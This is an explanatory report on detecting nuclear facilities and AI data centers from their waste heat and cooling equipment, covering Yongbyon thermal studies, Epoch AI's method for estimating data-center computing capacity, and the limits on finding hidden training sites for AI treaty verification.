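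Measuring a plant's power from its warm water is more difficult. An analyst who knows the flow of the discharge and its temperature before it mixes can calculate the heat directly with the cooling formula given earlier, but a satellite can measure the temperature and not the flow. *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, a page on an American research satellite, explains that once the discharge has mixed with the surface water, the analyst must instead estimate the thickness of the warm layer, which depends on the wind.

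Measurements of steam plumes have similar problems. At Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station in Georgia, researchers watched the infrared temperature of a plume change as one reactor shut down. Their estimates of the plume's volume from camcorder images were mostly 20 to 30 percent larger than those from a computer simulation, and one was twice as large, according to *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*. These methods detect changes in a plant's output well but measure its actual level much less precisely.

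Observers can learn little when they have no steam or warm water for comparison, as with China's Jinkouhe plant in Sichuan. China built this diffusion plant in the mid-1960s and has never said much about it, so outsiders did not know whether it was still running. *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), by Catherine Dill, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, includes a Landsat-8 image in which the two long process halls appear brighter than their surroundings. Dill took this as a first indication that the plant was operating. She noted that it would also be evidence against a switch to centrifuges, because a centrifuge plant would probably not show up in such an image.

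Dill had not yet calculated a temperature, and she did not compare the halls with an earlier image or with other large roofs nearby. After Portsmouth, such comparisons seem essential, because two long roofs in a green valley would look warm on a sunny day even if nothing was running beneath them. Dill had other reasons to think the plant was active, including local press reports and the lack of visible conversion work. The image is consistent with this evidence but adds only a little to it.

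### Thermal studies of Yongbyon

The most closely studied site is Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Its older reactor makes plutonium and is usually called the 5 MWe reactor because it is rated to produce 5 megawatts of electricity. A newer experimental light-water reactor stands beside it. The Radiochemical Laboratory extracts plutonium from used fuel, and another plant enriches uranium with centrifuges. International inspectors have had no access since 2009, so satellites have been the main source of information about all four facilities.

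38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) compared Landsat images from January 2015 to August 2016. The Radiochemical Laboratory looked much warmer in March 2016 than in March 2015, which agreed with visible-light evidence that North Korea was extracting plutonium. Comparing the same month in both years was a sensible way to reduce the sun's effect. The laboratory still looked warm in August, by which time the work had probably finished. The analysts suggested that the work or related work might have continued, or that the building might have been slow to cool. Sunshine is at least as likely a reason, since they had attributed similar warmth the previous summer to the dark roofs.

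A follow-up, 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017), reached bolder conclusions from ten images taken between September 2016 and June 2017. It reported at least two previously unknown campaigns to extract plutonium, based on months when the laboratory looked warmer. Its conclusions about the centrifuge plant were more cautious, because the extra warmth there could have come from enrichment or maintenance.

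The study's notes give good reasons to doubt all of this. The sensor picks up warm air as well as warm ground, and the wind at Yongbyon could carry heated air the 120 to 150 meters from the old reactor to the new one, a distance of only two or three Landsat-7 pixels. The analysts had no night images and wrote that they were "pushing Landsat data to its limits". 38 North took a more cautious position in 2021. According to Asia Business Daily, it held that steam and thermal signs alone could not show whether the laboratory was extracting plutonium or treating old waste.

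*Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described a much clearer sign in early 2022, when the river was frozen except for a half-circle of open water around the old reactor's discharge pipe. The analysts concluded that the reactor and its cooling system were running. They described other warm buildings at the site only as "occupied, but not necessarily operational", because people heat buildings in winter for many reasons.

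The same group then tested the method more systematically. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* compares 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with what UN experts and others had reported about each plant. It adjusts the temperatures for the season so that different months can be compared.

The reactors showed a strong thermal pattern in eight months, all during reported operation. In seven other months at least one reactor was running but the pattern was weak. In February 2023 Beyond Parallel found no pattern, although a visible-light image from three days earlier showed cooling water leaving the old reactor. The method therefore clearly detected a running reactor only about half the time.

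Beyond Parallel also stressed that it had found no false positives, meaning strong patterns while the reactors were off, and concluded that a strong pattern probably shows a reactor is operating. But the report describes only three images from times when the old reactor's operation was reportedly interrupted. A method that gave false alarms a third of the time would still have a 30 percent chance of giving none in three images. The weak pattern in one of the three, taken on 17 April, may also have been another missed detection, because visible-light images suggest that the cooling water was flowing from 12 to 20 April.

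Natural warm spots in the river can also be mistaken for a discharge. An image from January 2022 shows a warm spot just south of the reactors, which Beyond Parallel attributed to sunlit rocks and sand in shallow water.

Results for the other plants were worse. The centrifuge plant, which UN experts thought ran continuously from February 2022 to February 2024, looked clearly warm in 12 months of the study but had a weak or indistinct heat signal in 14. Beyond Parallel found that the Radiochemical Laboratory and the centrifuge plant sometimes gave ambiguous or contradictory signals for long periods. Both have dark roofs, and the laboratory is in a valley that traps warm air. Daily NK's *North Korea expands nuclear capabilities* used Landsat-9 images from mid-July 2025 to argue that both plants were operating and giving off high heat. The earlier mixed results are a reason for caution about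 that claim, especially because sun on dark roofs interferes most with heat readings in July.

HotSat-1 gave a much sharper view during its few months of operation, and its images separated the two reactors, which Landsat's did not. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes four images from late 2023, when the new reactor was starting up. The 28 October image showed little heat at either reactor. Haze weakened the image of 17 November, but by 23 November both reactors were warm and warmer water was leaving one pumping station. On 6 December warm water was visible at two separate outlets.

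38 North suggested from the images that the new reactor was being tested or in early operation, and the IAEA also reported increased activity there. A Stanford University project using HotSat-1 images also judged that a dormant North Korean reactor was now likely operational, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). However, SatVu is describing its own product, and because HotSat-1 failed after six months, there is still no long series of sharp images to compare with Beyond Parallel's test.

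### The reactor that looked cold

Between April and August 2025, North Korea repainted the walls of the old reactor building and resealed or replaced its roof. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reported that warm water kept flowing into the river during the work, so the reactor seems to have been running. Afterwards, the building no longer looked warm.

*North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor*, a Daily NK article by the South Korean satellite analyst Bruce Songhak Chung, compares temperatures at the reactor on two dates. In a Landsat-9 image from 25 April, the reactor area measured 22 to 23 °C and its surroundings averaged 19 °C. On 3 November the building measured 3 to 4 °C, below the local average, while the discharged water near the riverbank was 8 °C. Chung wrote that North Korea had probably covered the building with insulation.

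He followed this up in Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*. On 21 December the building was −5 to −6 °C and the river 0 to −1 °C. On 22 January 2026 the building was −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest across the river. Chung thought insulation was the best explanation but left open whether North Korea wanted to save energy or defeat thermal sensors.

Insulation could plausibly explain why the roof looks colder, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headlines suggest. 38 North described new paint and roof work and did not mention cladding. A new surface can change the roof's emissivity, and at these temperatures a drop of about 8 percent would make the roof look 5 °C colder without changing its real temperature. A brighter roof would also absorb less sunlight and so stay cooler.

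A poorly heated roof can fall to the temperature of the air, while fresh water stays at or above 0 °C until it freezes, and the reactor was also warming this stretch of the river. On 21 December the air was between −2 and −7 °C, so the building was about as cold as the air around it. Beyond Parallel had also found no heat over the same reactor in February 2023, two years before the renovation. One or two cold readings would not need an explanation, but the sustained change since summer 2025 does.

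Whatever the cause, the roof was a poor place to look for this reactor's heat. If the building were as hot inside as Portsmouth and had the same kind of roof, about half a megawatt would escape through the roof, or 2 percent of the output of a 25 MWt reactor. Insulation can reduce this leak, but the reactor must still shed the other 98 percent, which at Yongbyon goes into the river.

Observers have continued to track heat from the reactors at Yongbyon, North Korea. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, published a snowy image from 5 December in which hot water flows from the old reactor's cooling system and steam rises from its turbine building. Snow had melted around the new reactor's outlet and slightly on the roof of its turbine hall. RFA's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reported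 that discharge from the old reactor was visible from January to April 2026.

Outflow is more ambiguous for the new reactor. In November 2025, 38 North took the intermittent flow as a sign that the reactor was still being tested before full operation. Burkhard and Bridges noted that the IAEA thought the reactor had operated for about 70 percent of the year to August 2025 and had then probably shut down. Pumps can move water through a cold reactor, so outflow shows only that the cooling system is on. Melted snow or a warm patch in a thermal image is better evidence because it shows that the water has carried heat away.

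### Lakes, rivers and groundwater

Concern that a plant's heat could reveal it predates satellites. When the Soviet Union was planning its first plutonium works, at Mayak in the Urals, the program's chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, urged Lavrenti Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, in a letter to put the plant near a lake and cool it with lake water. Cooling towers, he wrote, would produce so much steam, especially in winter, that it would "compromise the concealment". Kim and colleagues quote the letter at second hand.

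His reasoning was sound when observers had only their eyes and a camera. A lake takes up the same heat as a tower but releases it slowly over a wide surface, with much less visible vapor. Thermal sensors removed much of that advantage, as the Landsat images of Chernobyl's pond show. Kim and colleagues judged the tactic less effective today.

They also noted that diluting the heat in a larger flow of air or water can hide it from both visible-light and thermal sensors. Al-Kibar, for example, would have barely warmed the Euphrates as a whole. Sensors with small pixels help most close to the outlet, before the water has mixed, because a warm patch 20 meters wide fills only a small part of a Landsat pixel but spans several pixels in a HotSat-2 image. But dilution requires a large intake and outlet, or large fans, which are visible in ordinary images.

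In a 2016 study, Kim and colleagues at the European Commission's research center in Ispra, Italy, went on to ask whether groundwater could cool a small reactor of a few tens of megawatts thermal, with the heat released underground. They found the idea feasible on paper but called the study preliminary, and they knew of no reactor that had been cooled this way. Such a site would have no steam plume or warm outflow, and in a place without surface water, the wellheads might be the only visible part of the cooling system.

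The study lists other signs that would remain: warmer ground at the surface, changes in the shape of the land, small earthquakes and altered groundwater chemistry. All could be faint, and some might appear only after the reactor had been operating for a while, so a satellite image would be a poor guide to whether the reactor was running that day. Kim and colleagues concluded that analysts would need to understand how such a system works and what geology it depends on, instead of relying on the familiar plume or outflow.

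The delay could also help inspectors who arrive after a reactor has stopped. A river carries a reactor's heat away within hours, but rock and groundwater hold it much longer. Much of the heat from making a bomb's worth of plutonium would still be in the ground, where inspectors with access to the site could measure it.

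## How power and cooling equipment reveal AI data centers

The largest AI data centers give off far more heat than the secret nuclear plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Each of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 147 megawatts, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tracks such sites. That is almost six times the heat that Syria's al-Kibar reactor was designed to produce. Most of the cooling equipment is outdoors, where researchers can count it in commercial satellite images and use the count to estimate a site's power and computing capacity.

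Companies announced the sites in this section, applied for permits and often published their planned capacity. The results therefore show what outsiders can learn about data centers built in the open, which is easier than finding a secret one.

### From the chip to the outside air

In many of the newest AI servers, liquid flows through a metal plate on top of each chip and carries heat to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to the building's circulating water. Fans in older servers blow air across the chips, and coils containing cold water then cool that air. Either way, the heat usually ends up in water, which pumps send to cooling equipment beside the building or on its roof.

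The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how the common types look from above:

- An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator. A refrigerant takes heat from the building's water, and fans blow outside air across the hot coils. From above, it is a long box with a grid of small fans.
- A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to more water, which flows to a cooling tower and sheds the heat there, partly by evaporation. The chiller is usually indoors. The tower is outdoors and has a few much larger fans.

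The equipment is outdoors because it needs so much air. If air alone carried away 147 megawatts and warmed by 10 °C, the fans would have to move about 12,000 cubic meters a second, some 240 times the flow estimated earlier for Fordow. At 5 meters a second, that air would need openings totaling about 2,400 square meters, a third of a soccer field. The units also need open space around them so that they do not draw their warm exhaust back in. Cooling towers need less air, but they would have to evaporate about 5,000 cubic meters of water a day to remove the same heat.

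### From fans to computing capacity

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. The method has six steps:

1. Find the site and confirm that it is a data center.
2. Identify the type of cooling.
3. Count the cooling units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans. This takes images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.
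4. Estimate the cooling capacity of each unit from a statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products.
5. Convert the total cooling capacity to IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment alone.
6. Estimate how many chips that power could run, and express their combined performance as a number of Nvidia H100 chips (H100-equivalents).

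The search usually starts with a tip, as it did at Natanz. Epoch AI gets its tips from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

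Analysts distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these details, the cooling model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by a standard industry rule.

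This close match confirms the cooling capacity but not how much computing equipment is inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's public record, lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building and does not explain the gap between that figure and the cooling capacity. Spare towers and extra capacity for hot days could account for some of it, but treating the towers' full capacity as IT power would overestimate IT power by a factor of 2.7.

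Abilene is better for following the later steps because Epoch AI had six estimates of its power. They came from sources such as company reports, the chips and the chillers, which have 24 fans each. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy. This is total power, which includes cooling and other overhead. For sites not run by the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI normally assumes that total power at full load is 1.4 times IT power:

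147 MW / 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power per building

In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gave the site 421 megawatts of IT power, or four buildings' worth, because the other four were complete but not confirmed to be running. Nvidia rates the B200 chips used in servers of this kind at 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. Each B200 has about 2.53 times the performance of an H100, so:

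421,000,000 W / (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 202,000 chips

202,000 × 2.53 ≈ 510,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own figure was 509,000. By November all eight buildings were apparently in use, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* listed 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

These power figures are all capacities. Across the sites Epoch AI covers, total power capacity is typically 20 to 50 percent above IT power, and average use is 60 to 80 percent of total capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Abilene's total capacity is about 1,150 megawatts at the 1.4 ratio of total to IT power, so its average use would be roughly 700 to 900 megawatts.

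### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In practice, the errors have been smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. The model is somewhat less accurate than that range suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the reference data.

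A more useful figure is Epoch AI's estimate that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Abilene, that range would be about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The six estimates agree more closely than this, so the true uncertainty there is probably smaller.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first treated the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistically high for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area.

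The last step depends on knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the date. At Omaha, the first and third buildings have the same IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that the first, opened in 2024, holds 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, opened in 2026, holds 111,000. Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, so each H100-equivalent uses about 2.6 times as much power as at Abilene.

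### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database of 99 sites covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how much computing capacity companies have installed. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power.

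Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database of 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the 15 million that chipmakers had delivered. As the database grew to 86 sites by September 2026, its estimated share rose to 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The old percentage still appears in newer work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July paper on enforcing international AI agreements, says Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15 percent of 20.2 million chips. The paper seems to combine the November 2025 percentage with a different total, since 2.5 million is about 12 percent of 20.2 million.

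These percentages don't measure how much computing is hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, covers the United States more fully than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also notes that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing. Epoch AI may not yet have added a site even if the company has announced it and filed permits for it.

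### Ajman and Colossus

Satellite images are particularly useful for checking companies' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates with statements by its builder, Khazna. The plan was for 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, or 100 megawatts in total.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the site's outline. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show that workers were still covering the base layer with what look like concrete slabs. The steel frame seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but on the ordinary reading the announcement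 was about four months early.

Khazna also first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase. That is 26 months after groundbreaking, within the 18 to 30 months that such projects usually take.

The second case was Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, where the equipment on the site did not match the company's permits. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. The photographs came from a flight commissioned for the purpose, though by the study's account satellite images would also have been good enough to count the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows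 12.

Power use at Colossus can also be estimated from either its cooling equipment or its substations. The cooling equipment gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the roughly 300 megawatts expected from the grid. The substations gave a closer estimate of 308 megawatts. The local utility had labeled one on a satellite image as having a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, another was about the same size, and a small existing substation added 8 megawatts. But this estimate relied on the utility's label, which an observer of a secret site would not have.

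The Federation's study concluded that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI, so was not a skeptic of the method.

### Signs that a site is running

Finished buildings can stand empty for months before the chips arrive, so Epoch AI looks for signs that the cooling is running. One sign is color fringes around the fans, which appear because many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart and the spinning blades move in that time. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites fringes on many fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating.

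A March 2026 image of Huawei's Horinger site showed water vapor above some of the first building's cooling towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Epoch AI judged that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. The missing vapor was weak evidence of this because vapor is hard to see in warm or dry air. By May, cars were parked outside Building 4, and fringes had appeared on some of its fans, which suggested that they were moving. Moving fans are better evidence, but operators also run them during tests, so they do not show how many chips are working.

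Thermal images may also show which parts of a data center are running. In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image, with pixels 3.5 meters wide, of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Bitcoin machines give off heat in the same way as AI chips. The image shows heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu said it made clear which parts of the facility were active.

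SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com's article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* pointed to a 700-megawatt facility owned by Riot Platforms. The article also said that HotSat-1 had most likely taken the picture in 2023, so the activity that SatVu called "near-real-time" was probably about two years old. SatVu published no operating records with the image to confirm its interpretation. The 700-megawatt figure for the mine's power use was already public and was not calculated from the heat in the image.

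*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, published by SynMax, a company that sells information about energy projects, describes a drone flight in March 2026 over a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland data center. The building had a reported startup date of October 2025, but all the cooling units across its roof were cold. SynMax concluded that the building had no power yet. The image is good evidence that the building was not drawing anywhere near 50 megawatts, although a few servers under test might not have warmed the units noticeably.

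Cooling equipment that is warm only in places is harder to interpret. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* reports that some sections of a cooling array were warm in August 2026, two months after Microsoft had called its first Fairwater facility fully operational. SynMax interpreted this as a partial or growing load. That is consistent with Microsoft's statement, because a finished data center rarely uses all its capacity at once and may keep some cooling units in reserve.

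### Where the method stops working

Most of these examples are sites of 50 megawatts or more. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data center could be and still be distinguishable from other buildings by its cooling. They based their answer on manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings, and assumed nobody was hiding the site.

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How common such equipment is on US commercial buildings |
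|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

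A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of large cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center needs the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, it fits into a 12-meter shipping container, and its condensers look like ordinary air conditioning.

The percentages in the table do not fully explain the difference, because central chillers are about as rare among all buildings as towers are among smaller ones. The amount of cooling relative to the building's size is more revealing. Ten megawatts of cooling in a 2,000-square-meter building is 5,000 watts per square meter, while an office might need about 100. A one-megawatt data center can need just as much cooling per square meter, but it may take up one room of a much larger building, where a few chillers on the roof would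 look normal.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

This agrees with the table but does not locate the limit precisely. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could have started to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

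They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which is crucial in a wide search. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give analysts almost 6,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though that is probably too low.

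Small data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records. A data center draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines also have steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data center is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

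Large AI data centers can also be hard to identify by their cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans when seen from above, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which together probably draw well over 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, and the researchers recognized the ones in Mississippi by their design. Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space.

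Better chips also let a small site do more computing. The record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites doubles about every two years. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Google's first Omaha building, and about 14,000 at the efficiency of the third. If satellite searches keep failing somewhere below 10 megawatts, a single missed building will be able to hold more and more computing capacity.

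## Whether a large AI data center could stay hidden

A data center big enough to train a leading AI model would use far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, so it should be much harder to hide. Still, researchers who study how to enforce possible international limits on AI don't rule out a hidden one. Their studies describe no real case, and their evidence comes from physical calculations and from illegal cryptocurrency mines, which are much smaller computing sites whose owners tried to hide them from power companies.

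### How much power a hidden site would need

Studies often use 100,000 H100 chips as an example of a large training site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of such a site at about 130 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculates 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with servers and network switches included, and gives 200 as a plausible upper figure for newer hardware. These totals are close to the 175 megawatts of Tarmiya's substation. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs 650 to 7,500 times less power, depending on how efficient its machines are.

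A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be much smaller than the largest openly built sites. OpenAI's Abilene site has about a million, and one of its eight buildings holds roughly 127,000. The hidden site would therefore be about the size of one Abilene building and would have a similar amount of heat to get rid of.

A smaller site could still exceed some proposed limits on AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips drawing about 10 megawatts would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month. Reaching 10²⁷ would take 100,000 chips most of a year.

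### What would stay visible

Researchers discuss four ways in which a large site might escape notice. Each would hide some of the usual signs but leave others.

| Setting | What it would hide | Signs during construction | Signs in its supplies | Signs during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | The computer halls | Excavated rock, tunnel entrances, traffic | Power lines, transformers | Warm air or water leaving the site |
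| Inside an industrial building | The building's purpose | New electrical and cooling equipment | Heavy power use without matching raw materials | A steady load and too much cooling for the stated work |
| Under the sea | The computers and most visible heat | Work at shipyards, barges, cable-laying ships | A power connection on shore | Repair ships, underwater noise |
| With its own power station | Electricity use in grid records | Turbines, engines or a reactor | Fuel pipelines or deliveries | Exhaust and extra heat |

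An underground data center would still have to send its heat to the surface. In a year, a 150-megawatt site would give off enough heat to warm a tenth of a cubic kilometer of rock by 20 °C. Heat spreads through rock by only a few meters a year, so air or water would have to carry nearly all of it away. Analysts found the ventilation shaft at Iran's Fordow plant, which by the highest estimate gave off about 1/250 as much heat.

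Digging would also leave rubble. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten give, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20,000 square meters of floor. If the halls were six meters high, the loosened rock would make a heap ten meters high covering two and a half soccer fields, not counting rock removed to make room for tunnels or cooling equipment. Satellites could easily see such a heap, but mines and missile bases produce them too. Scher and Thiergart note that sensors designed to detect underground construction may not reveal its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten add that vibration sensors have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

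Observers of an industrial building would look for a mismatch between its power supply and its stated purpose, like the one inspectors noticed at Tarmiya, where the supply was too large for a transformer factory. Aluminium smelters, like large data centers, can draw 150 megawatts day and night. At roughly 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, that much power makes about 94,000 tonnes of metal a year, which requires about 180,000 tonnes of alumina, or 500 tonnes a day. A data center receives no such deliveries and ships no metal. Observers would miss this difference if they saw only the substation, but they would probably notice it if they watched the gates for a week.

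A private power station would keep the site's consumption out of the utility's records but make the site hotter. Engines or turbines that are 40 percent efficient would need 375 megawatts of fuel energy to supply 150 megawatts of electricity, and all of that energy would end up as heat. If the fuel were diesel, the site would need about 30 road tankers a day. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A reactor needs no daily fuel deliveries, but one that produced 150 megawatts of electricity would release about 450 megawatts of heat, eighteen times what Syria's al-Kibar reactor was designed to produce.

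Koopmanschap and Barten expect that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make off-grid sites normal. Analysts would then have more known generators to check, and a generator alone would be weaker evidence of a hidden data center.

### The underwater case

Teague and colleagues' study of underwater data centers is the most detailed study of any of these settings. An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, with a cable to shore for power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, and a site with 100,000 H100s would need more than 600 times as much. The largest working example in the study, near Shanghai, is only partly underwater and was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

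Teague and colleagues assumed capsules of 2 megawatts each, so that 150 to 200 megawatts would take 75 to 100 of them. With 15 to 30 meters between capsules, the site would cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares of seabed. They then asked how much it would warm the sea, using the same relation between heat, flow and temperature that governs a reactor's cooling water:

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of a cubic meter of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

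The width, depth and current speed together give the volume of water that crosses the site each second. For moving water, Teague and colleagues chose values that would make the heat easy to see: 200 megawatts, a width of only 100 meters, and mixing through only the top 10 meters. They took 0.3 °C as the largest rise that natural variation would hide, and solved for the current:

200,000,000 W / (4,000,000 J/m³·°C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

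Coastal currents at such sites are usually much faster than this, so Teague and colleagues concluded that satellites would seldom detect the heat. Under the same assumptions, a current of 0.5 meters a second would limit the rise to 0.1 °C. If the heat instead mixed through the full 35 meters of water across a site 300 meters wide, the rise would be about 0.01 °C, as small as the rise al-Kibar would have caused in the Euphrates.

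A lake or sheltered inlet would be a poor place to hide a data center, because calm water warms much more than fast-moving water. If a site 300 meters wide releases 150 megawatts of heat into water moving at 0.005 meters a second, the water warms by 0.68 °C when the heat mixes through a depth of 35 meters. In summer, when the heat may mix only through the top 10 meters, the water warms by about 2.4 °C.

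The 0.3 °C limit is the least certain part of this estimate. It comes from the natural variation of sea temperatures across ocean basins, but an analyst would compare one patch of water with the water beside it and could combine many images. If the variation were random, averaging 36 clear images would reduce it from 0.3 to 0.05 °C, and a steady rise of 0.15 °C might then stand out. However, tides would move and blur the warm patch, and the analyst would need to know roughly where to look.

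Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers. Teague and colleagues explain that this is a weak precedent for finding a data center on the seabed, because the plant is far larger and discharges its water at one point on the surface. The plant generates about 5,900 megawatts of electricity, and nuclear plants typically release about twice as much energy in waste heat as they generate in electricity.

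Sound is a somewhat better sign but does not travel far enough to make a search easy. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, or 100 or 120 cycles a second depending on the country. Teague and colleagues estimated that a floating microphone could pick up a large site from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so investigators would probably need sonar images of the seabed to be sure.

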